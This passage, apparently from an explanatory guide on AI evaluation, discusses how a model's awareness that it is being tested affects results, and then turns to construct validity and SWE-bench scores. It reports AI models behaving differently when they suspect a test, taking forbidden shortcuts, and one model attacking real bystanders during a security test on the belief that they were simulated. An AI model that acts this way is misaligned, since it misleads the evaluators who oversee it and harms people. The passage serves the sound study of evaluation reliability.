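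To judge from the 96% how unrepresentative the test was, an evaluator also needs to know how often the model suspects a test in real use and how suspicion affects its behaviour. A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without concluding that it is, and it might also do so during much of its ordinary work. Suppose it suspects a test in 96% of tests and 90% of real tasks, and the situation affects its behaviour only through this suspicion. Its rate of misbehaviour can then differ by at most 6 percentage points between tests and use. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real tasks, the difference could be as large as 91 points.

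Evidence about that effect is mixed:

- A forum post, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports adding one line to a coding task to say that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. For Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The post calls these results, from a couple of days' work, very tentative.
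- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI. All six did *worse* in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, upwards if the description was correct and downwards if it was wrong.
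- In an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that such people were simulated as well.
- *Propensities Please* (2026) examined 13 models with public weights on simple tests that they recognized as tests. None showed signs of behaving well for that reason. Most either refused the bad action on grounds of honesty or took it anyway.

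So an evaluator can't assume that tests make models look better than they are and subtract a fixed amount from their scores. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes between whether a model recognizes a test and whether it behaves the same regardless. An evaluator could safely judge a model by its test results if it always recognized tests but behaved the same in them as in use. cheema criticizes Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 for giving little or no estimate of how recognition changes the model's behaviour.

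The problem may grow with further training. OpenAI found that its o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen as some of their reinforcement learning progressed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company supplements its fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and adversarial audits. Observing real use avoids the question of whether a test is realistic, but rare failures may go undetected until they have done harm.

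### Which claims a score can support

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports the claim drawn from it. The term comes from psychology, where an intelligence test score shows how someone answered a set of questions, and further argument is needed to treat it as a measure of intelligence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies the idea to machine learning. A benchmark measures how well a model does on one dataset by one measure of error. Drawing any broader claim from that result requires extra assumptions, which differ from claim to claim.

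| Claim | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| The model will do about as well on new cases from the same source | The test cases are numerous, random draws and independent of the model |
| The model is better at classifying images in general | The benchmark represents that task well, and other reasonable benchmarks agree |
| A government should use this weather model | The score reflects the consequences of decisions based on the forecasts |
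| Nobody can predict how these young people's lives will turn out | Larger samples or better inputs wouldn't have allowed good predictions |

The last claim comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to predict events in young people's lives in which every model did poorly. It would be a claim about the noise floor, which low scores alone can't establish.

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the intended claim precisely, listing the assumptions it needs, collecting evidence for and against each, and then narrowing the claim to what the evidence supports. Software benchmarks show how much narrowing a claim can need. SWE-bench Verified tests AI agents on real problems from open-source projects and checks their code with automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of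 the solutions that passed. If an agent of that period passed the tests on 70% of the problems and the same rejection rate applied, a developer could expect acceptable code on only about 35%. The 70% would correctly measure how often the agent's code passed the tests, but most developers want to know how often they could accept the code.
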